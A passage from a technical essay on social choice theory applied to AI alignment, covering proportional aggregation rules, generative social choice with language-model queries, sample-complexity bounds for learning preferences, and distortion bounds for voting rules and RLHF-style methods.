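But the compromise can be strange. Suppose the 60 per cent care only about helping patients with many dependants, the 40 per cent care only about helping those with few, and the other feature is years gained. The angular mean then has a weight of 0.31 on dependants and either 0.95 or −0.95 on years gained, and a tie-breaking rule chooses the sign. Both groups get their share of agreement, but mostly because the ranking depends on a feature neither group cares about.

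Proportionality in each separate batch is harder. No fixed linear rule can guarantee it, because a batch may lie almost on a line, and then one of two opposed groups loses nearly every pair. The expected shortfall shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size. Proportional Sequential Borda guarantees proportionality in each batch, up to rounding. It repeatedly picks the Borda winner and then reduces each voter's weight according to how much that voter contributed to the win. But it needs a new election for every batch and doesn't produce a reward.

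The paper tested the rules on weight vectors learned from 19 participants in the food-rescue study, 404 respondents in a kidney study, and 137 voters in the Moral Machine data. The candidates were artificial and came in batches of ten, drawn evenly from all directions. On the original vectors, all the rules performed about equally well, because the voters were fairly similar. The average angle between two voters' vectors was 62 degrees for food rescue, 57 for kidneys and 21 for Moral Machine. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used models of whole countries as its Moral Machine voters. If the 137 voters are also countries, averaging within each country may have hidden much of the disagreement.

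To create more conflict, the paper kept only the two features on which voters' angles varied most. The table gives the worst-off voter's agreement as a multiple of that voter's fair share, so any value below 1 is a violation.

| Data with two features | Voters | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food rescue | 19 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
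| Kidney | 404 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 137 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

The angular mean always passes, and the ordinary average fails twice. But the standard is very low when each person counts as a separate type. A single kidney respondent's fair share is 1/404 of the pairs, so a value of 3.3 means the worst-off respondent agrees with less than 1 per cent of the collective ranking. A random ranking would agree with everyone on about half the pairs. The angular mean has a clearer advantage in the paper's small samples, which were chosen for strong disagreement. The ordinary average and the Borda count often fell below 1 in these samples, while the angular mean did not get worse as the number of voters grew.

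### When nobody can list the candidates

Predicted ballots still need a list of candidates. A food-rescue service has one because it knows which organisations accept donations. But a group that wants to agree on a written statement has to choose candidates from countless possible statements, and a model of each voter can't show which ones to put on the ballot. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, where an intermediate option could not win, however popular it might have been, because it was not on the ballot.

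They propose that a language model should write the candidates as well as predict people's opinions of them. Participants first explain their views in their own words. The method then uses two kinds of query. A discriminative query takes a participant and a statement and returns the participant's utility for that statement. A generative query takes a group of participants and a number r, and returns the statement that maximizes the r-th highest utility in the group. If r equals the size of the group, this statement maximizes the utility of the least satisfied member.

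The aim is a slate of k statements that represents n participants proportionally. With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process searches for the statement whose 20th-highest utility is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, removes them, then repeats with the rest.

The result satisfies an axiom called balanced justified representation. The axiom rules out any group of at least n/k people for whom some statement would give every member a utility of at least t, while every member's assigned statement gives them less than t. Suppose such a group existed. In the round when the process first removed one of its members, the whole group was still present, so their preferred statement was available and would have given at least 20 people a utility of at least t. The generative query must have found a statement at least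 as good by this measure, so everyone removed in that round, including the member of the group, got at least t, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument covers all possible statements, including those nobody has written, because it assumes that both queries are perfect. The discriminative query must correctly predict each participant's utility for statements they have never seen, and the generative query must find the best of all possible statements. The two-electorate argument would apply again if participants with different utilities explained their views in the same way.

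Prompt length is another constraint, since a generative query has to include information about everyone in the group. Fish and colleagues prove that no process can guarantee the axiom if its generative queries cover slightly fewer than n/k people, and that queries covering up to an eighth of the participants may require an exponential number of attempts. Random samples of participants are enough if opinions have limited complexity. The complexity d is the size of the largest group in which, for every subset, there is a statement that everyone in the subset and nobody else in the group rates above some threshold. The sample size is proportional to k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. It doesn't depend on n, so the method could in principle work for a whole country. But k⁴ is already 625 for five statements, so sampling doesn't help with 100 participants.

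Fish and colleagues tested the queries in a survey of 100 US residents about abortion policy. They asked GPT-4o to predict how each participant rated each of five statements on a scale from 0 to 6, given the participant's written answers and ratings of the other four. The average error was 0.93 points. When a participant rated two statements differently, the predictions ordered them correctly 87.4 per cent of the time, which is about as accurate as the food-rescue models.

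The generative query was harder to implement. GPT-4o didn't respond well to the number r, and it had trouble finding groups of people who could agree. The researchers therefore had it rate each participant on 50 features taken from summaries of the answers, used a clustering algorithm to find like-minded groups, and asked the model only to write a statement for a given group. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) present another implementation, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), in a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*.

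In the original pilot, a new sample of 100 residents rated the five statements, and the researchers matched 20 residents to each statement. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". These ratings don't test whether the axiom holds. It would be violated if 20 people preferred another statement to the ones they were given, and the survey couldn't detect this if the language model never generated that statement.

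## How far can guarantees from a sample reach?

The abortion survey couldn't test a claim about every possible statement, but a sample can support a weaker claim. If we test a reward on randomly drawn pairs of candidates, we can bound how often it will misorder other pairs drawn in the same way. This limits the average error, but a single misordered pair can break Pareto optimality.

A reward can agree with the majority on about 99 per cent of pairs and still reverse every unanimous preference. Suppose candidates have two features, and two of three voters have a voter vector at 0 degrees while the third has one at 178 degrees. Each voter prefers the directions within 90 degrees of their own vector, so all three prefer only the directions between 88 and 90 degrees. If comparison directions are evenly spread, about 1.1 per cent of pairs are unanimous. A collective reward at −2 degrees reverses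 all of these pairs but agrees with the majority on the other 98.9 per cent.

In general, if a reward misorders a share ε of all pairs and unanimous pairs make up a share ρ, it may misorder up to ε/ρ of the unanimous ones. In the example, cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent would limit misordering to about 9 per cent of unanimous pairs. Only an error rate of zero would satisfy the axiom.

The bound also depends on later candidates resembling the sample. If some kinds of pair become up to 20 times as common, an error rate of 1 per cent can rise to 20 per cent. Reinforcement learning makes such shifts likely, because it steers a language model towards high-reward responses that may have been rare in the data.

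### Predicting answers and recovering weights

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies a single voter whose weights are nonnegative and add up to one. The analyst sees the voter's answers to pairwise comparisons drawn from an unknown distribution, and may want to predict the answers to new comparisons or estimate the weights.

Prediction is the easier task. If the voter never makes a mistake, a number of comparisons proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε is enough to learn a reward that, with probability at least 1 − δ, mispredicts at most a fraction ε of new pairs. This holds for any distribution of pairs.

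A model can predict a voter's choices accurately without estimating the voter's weights accurately. Suppose that in every pair, one kidney patient has more of both features than the other. Any positive weights then predict all the answers, so the answers don't show how the voter trades decades against dependants. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik prove that for many distributions, no practical number of comparisons is enough to estimate the weights, even without noise.

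The difficulty disappears if the analyst can choose the pairs. With two features, the analyst can ask whether a dependant is worth more than half a decade and then, depending on the answer, whether it is worth more than a quarter or three quarters of a decade. Ten such questions locate a value between 0 and 1 to within about a thousandth. The same paper gives efficient methods for any number of features, with or without noise in the answers.

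When answers are noisy, no method can predict preferences efficiently for every distribution of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two rewards differ by 0.001, a voter picks the better candidate 50.025 per cent of the time. An analyst would need about 11 million answers to be 95 per cent sure which candidate is better, and a distribution could consist entirely of such pairs. This result is less harsh than it seems, because it counts a mistake on a near-tie as a full error although the voter hardly cares. Prediction can still be efficient if near-ties are rare and answers become reliable quickly enough as the difference in reward grows.

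Noise can even help an analyst estimate the weights. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik cite an earlier result by Zhu and colleagues that Bradley–Terry answers are enough to estimate them if the comparisons vary sufficiently in every direction. The frequency of each answer shows how large the difference in reward is, which a voter who never errs doesn't reveal.

### Sampling people as well as candidates

All of these results assume one underlying reward. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, allows people to disagree and samples them together with the questions. Each data point is a randomly chosen person's opinion on a randomly chosen issue. If every issue has two possible outcomes, as in a comparison of two responses, the required sample size is

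$$|S| \ge \frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\, V \left(\log V + \log \frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

for some constant c. Here V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the permitted collective results, meaning the largest number of issues on which they can produce every combination of outcomes. For linear rewards it is at most the number of features, d.

With a sample of this size, the share of sampled opinions that a collective result agrees with is within ε of the share it agrees with in the whole population. This holds for all permitted results at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. When it holds, the permitted result that agrees with the most sampled opinions is within 2ε of the highest agreement any permitted result could reach in the whole population.

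That guarantee doesn't ensure that the learned reward respects unanimous preferences. For the three voters at 0 and 178 degrees, the best linear reward agrees with 67.0 per cent of individual opinions, while the reward that reverses every unanimous pair agrees with 65.9 per cent. A bound with ε = 0.01 allows a shortfall of two percentage points, so it can't rule out the second reward.

Qiu also covers scoring rules, such as the Borda count, on issues with more than two outcomes. One bound for these rules requires a sample size proportional to the number of issues, so it can't support conclusions about issues nobody was asked about.

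A larger sample doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem either. Qiu proves that if issues have at least three outcomes and every combination of collective rankings is permitted, no rule based on samples can satisfy probabilistic versions of Pareto optimality and independence together with a convergence condition. A second theorem, for stronger conditions, covers cases where only some combinations are permitted. There, the impossibility holds exactly when the restrictions leave a certain kind of cycle among the possible rankings on at least one issue.

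### What one comparison per voter reveals

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* gets much more from very short answers by assuming that the analyst chooses the questions. It also assumes that every voter vector has length 1 and that, for any direction, the analyst can find two candidates who differ in that direction. Each voter then compares one pair of candidates who differ in a random direction.

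This is enough to estimate the average voter vector, for the same reason that Bradley–Terry fitting on balanced data recovers its direction. If we average over all directions, counting those a voter rejects as zero, the result is the voter's own vector times a known constant c_d, which is at least 1/√(2πd). In practice T different voters answer one question each, and the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{c_d\, T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} b_i\, q_i$$

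where qᵢ is the direction put to voter i, and bᵢ is 1 if the voter prefers it and 0 otherwise. A single term is very inaccurate, but the errors cancel out as T grows. About (d/ε²) log(1/δ) voters, up to a constant factor, are enough to bring the estimate within ε of the true average. The expected squared error is at most πd/T, so with 768 features and a typical error of 0.1, the bound requires about 241,000 voters.

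A candidate's average reward is the sum of its features weighted by the average voter vector, so the analyst can use an estimate of that vector to score candidates that nobody has judged. If the estimate is within ε of the true vector and the feature vectors have length at most B, the candidate with the highest estimated score on any list has an average reward within 2εB of the best on that list.

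Whether the estimate satisfies Pareto optimality depends on how much the voters differ, and this is hardest to guarantee when they agree completely. The true average lies in the voters' cone and respects every unanimous preference. Suppose half of a population has the kidney weights (1, 0.5) and the other half has (1, 0.9), both scaled to length 1. The average is then about 0.13 from the nearest edge of the cone, so any estimate closer to the average than that also satisfies the axiom. But if all voters have the same vector, the cone is a single ray, and any error in direction reverses some unanimous preference.

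One comparison per voter doesn't reveal how much the voters differ. Suppose half of one electorate has the vector (1, 0) and half has (−1, 0), while a second electorate is split between (0, 1) and (0, −1). Almost every comparison divides both electorates evenly. But a candidate at (1, 0) gives half of the first electorate a reward of 1 and the other half −1, and everyone in the second a reward of 0. A planner who dislikes inequality might use risk-adjusted welfare, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average reward. That planner should choose a candidate at (0, 1) over one at (1, 0) in the first electorate, and the reverse in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that the same limit applies to voters who answer with Bradley–Terry noise.

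We can tell the electorates apart by asking each voter two questions, one about the direction (1, 1) and one about (1, −1). Everyone in the first electorate either prefers both directions or rejects both, while everyone in the second prefers exactly one.

The paper generalises this with moments. The kth moment gives the average, over all voters, of each product of k weights, so the second moment determines how much any candidate's reward varies between voters.

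| Questions per voter | What the answers determine | Sufficient number of voters, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | The average voter vector | d/ε² |
| Two comparisons | The second moment | d/ε² |
| k comparisons | The kth moment | (2π)ᵏ k d^⌈k/2⌉/ε² |
| Two comparisons | Every moment, and so the whole distribution | k(d + 1)^(3k+2)/ε² for the kth moment |
| One question about a strong preference | The whole distribution, for almost every threshold of "strong" | Not yet known |

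The result in the fourth row is remarkable in theory, but its guarantee requires a very large number of voters. For the third moment with ten features, reducing the comparisons per voter from three to two raises the bound on the number of voters needed from about 25,000 to about 285 billion, leaving out the factors that both bounds share. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer voters.

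Even the second moment requires more voters than the table suggests, because the error in risk-adjusted welfare is proportional to the square root of ε. Under the paper's bound, halving that error requires 16 times as many voters, compared with four times as many for average reward.

### How much welfare can a rule lose?

Developers' existing survey data seldom cover every direction, and often nobody can survey the voters again. Distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best total reward and the total reward of what the rule selects, can still give a guarantee. It handles unseen candidates better than the axioms do because it allows the rule to select something somewhat worse than the best option.

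The kidney respondents who rank the judged patients C, A, B value a dependant at between a third of a decade and a full decade. If a decade has a weight of 1, the unseen patient D's reward is 4 and C's is between 7/3 and 5. Choosing D therefore guarantees at least 80 per cent of the best possible reward, while choosing C guarantees only about 58 per cent. If everyone submits this ballot, choosing D also guarantees 80 per cent of the best possible total reward. Drawing D with probability 0.68 and C otherwise raises the guarantee to 86 per cent. The two-electorate argument still rules out a guarantee of Pareto optimality here, but the voters' loss can be bounded.

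*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* proves general bounds of this kind. In its main model, each candidate's feature values and each voter's weights are nonnegative and add up to one. Each voter's weight vector must also be a weighted average of the candidates' feature vectors, so the candidates must be varied enough to represent every voter's tastes.

| What the rule can use | Rules that may draw the winner at random | Rules that must name one winner |
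|---|---|---|
| Rankings and feature vectors | Best possible distortion is of order √d | Best possible distortion is between order d² and order d³ |
| Rankings only | At most of order d | Nobody knows whether any bound in terms of d exists |

None of these bounds depends on the number of candidates, m. In the older model, where each voter's rewards across all candidates add up to one, the best randomised rule has distortion of order √m, or about 1,000 for a million responses. In the linear model with ten features, the guarantee is a factor of 2√10, or about 6. Adding near-copies of a response worsens a bound based on m but doesn't affect one based on the number of features, d.

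The d³ bound comes from a rule called maximum coordinate plurality. For each feature, the rule shortlists a candidate with the highest value, then holds a plurality vote among the shortlisted candidates. Every voter puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature, and some shortlisted candidate has a value of at least 1/d on that feature, so the voter's favourite on the shortlist gives them a reward of at least 1/d². With n voters and at most d shortlisted candidates, the winner gets at least n/d votes, so its total reward is at least n/d³. No candidate's total can exceed n, so the best candidate's total is at most d³ times the winner's.

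The rule needs judgements on at most d candidates. All the others can be missing from the ballots, and the guarantee still compares the winner with the best of them. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With three features, the winner provides at least 1/27 of the best total reward. With 768 features, the bound falls to about 1 in 450 million.

Another rule from the same paper uses no ballots. It chooses a lottery over candidates that brings the average feature vector as close as possible, by a standard measure, to a vector with equal entries. This gives every voter an expected reward of at least 1/d, so the rule's distortion is at most d. Its worst-case distortion is therefore lower than that of any rule that uses ballots but must name one winner.

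Even the best randomised rule can't do better than order √d. Suppose there are 100 features and ten equal groups of voters, each ranking a different candidate first. One group cares only about its first choice, and everyone else is indifferent between all the candidates. The rankings don't reveal which group this is, and any rule must give some group's first choice a probability of at most a tenth. If that group is the one that cares, the best candidate has an average reward of 0.109, but the rule achieves at most 0.019, a ratio of about 5.7.

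*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* nearly maximises average reward despite this limit because its analyst isn't confined to a fixed set of rankings. Comparisons in every direction would soon show which voters were nearly indifferent between these candidates.

The distortion paper also describes how to compute the best guarantee for a given set of ballots, as in the kidney example, by solving a series of linear programs. The method also works with partial rankings. The researchers tested it on film ratings from MovieLens, with 100 voters and 25 films at a time, and on the abortion survey's 100 participants and five statements. It gave better guarantees than the other rules, and its advantage appeared to grow with the number of features. Worst-case distortion fell as features were added, although the theoretical lower bounds rise, which suggests that the worst cases are unusual in practice.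 However, the researchers fitted new vectors for each number of features, so the preferences may also have changed between runs. The voters had ranked every candidate, so the experiments don't show how the rules perform with unseen candidates.

### Distortion in alignment methods

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) drops the assumption of linear rewards. As Halpern and colleagues describe the model, each annotator's rewards for the responses to a prompt are between 0 and 1, and annotators answer with Bradley–Terry noise. An annotator chooses a over b with probability σ(η(r(a) − r(b))), where a larger η makes choices more sensitive to differences in reward.

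Suppose η is 10. One annotator in ten gives response X a reward of 1 and Y a reward of 0, while the other nine give X a reward of 0 and Y a reward of 0.022. The first group almost always chooses X, but the others choose Y only slightly more often than X, so the choices split evenly overall. X's average reward is 0.1, five times Y's average of 0.02. Swapping the names X and Y gives a second population that produces the same data. A rule that always picks the same winner from such data must therefore, in one of the two populations, pick the response with a fifth of the other's average reward.

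The factor of five is η/2. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each annotator contributes one comparison and η is large, no rule, randomised or not, can guarantee a distortion much below η/2. Without the usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model, Bradley–Terry reward learning has a worst-case distortion of at least about η and at most on the order of η².

Nash learning from human feedback attains the best possible bound. It looks for a distribution over responses that wins at least half of the comparisons against any other distribution, and it does so without fitting a reward. The best mix of budgets in Brandl and Brandt's example has the same property. When the majorities form a symmetric cycle of three responses, the distribution gives each response probability one third.

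These bounds don't grow with the number of responses, but they require knowing the share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair. They therefore don't cover responses without comparisons, unless another model accurately predicts the missing shares.

### What a welfare bound leaves out

A rule with bounded distortion can overrule everyone. Suppose three films are described by their shares of comedy, action and romance.

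| Film | Comedy | Action | Romance | Reward for every voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.344 |
| Y | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.272 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.460 |

Every voter has the weights (0.52, 0.40, 0.08), which satisfy the model's restrictions. Maximum coordinate plurality shortlists X and Y, because Z doesn't have the highest value on any feature. X wins, although every voter ranks Z first. The distortion on this profile is 1.34, far below the bound of 27.

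A rule that maximised total reward exactly would never violate Pareto optimality, because a candidate that every voter prefers to another always has a higher total. Violations become possible when the rule only has to come within some factor of the highest total.

The factor depends on where the scale of rewards starts. If each kidney respondent weights decades and dependants equally, C's reward is 5 and D's is 4, so choosing D gives a ratio of 1.25. Adding ten to every reward changes nobody's preferences but reduces the ratio to 15/14, or about 1.07. Normalising the vectors fixes the scale by assumption. Pareto optimality requires no such assumption because it depends only on how each respondent ranks the candidates.

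Even an exact maximum of total reward can be bad for some voters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* therefore maximises total welfare subject to limits on the harm to any person or group. It measures a voter's welfare as the average reward over the decisions the system will face, minus the average reward from choosing between the two options by coin toss.

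Suppose half of the decisions offer one more unit of the first feature and half offer one more unit of the second. Two voters have weights (2, 1), and the third has (−3, 1). Always choosing the extra unit maximises total welfare and, measured relative to a coin toss, gives the voters 0.75, 0.75 and −0.5. If nobody may do worse than a coin toss, the best system chooses the extra unit of the first feature only two thirds of the time and the extra unit of the second every time. The voters then get about 0.42, 0.42 and 0, so protecting the third voter reduces the total from 1 to 0.83.

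The system still follows every unanimous preference among these decisions, because the constrained optimum also maximises a weighted sum of the voters' welfare, with extra weight on anyone at the limit. But the limit applies to an average over decisions. The third voter loses two thirds of the decisions about the first feature, and would do worse than under a coin toss if such decisions became more common than the planner assumed.
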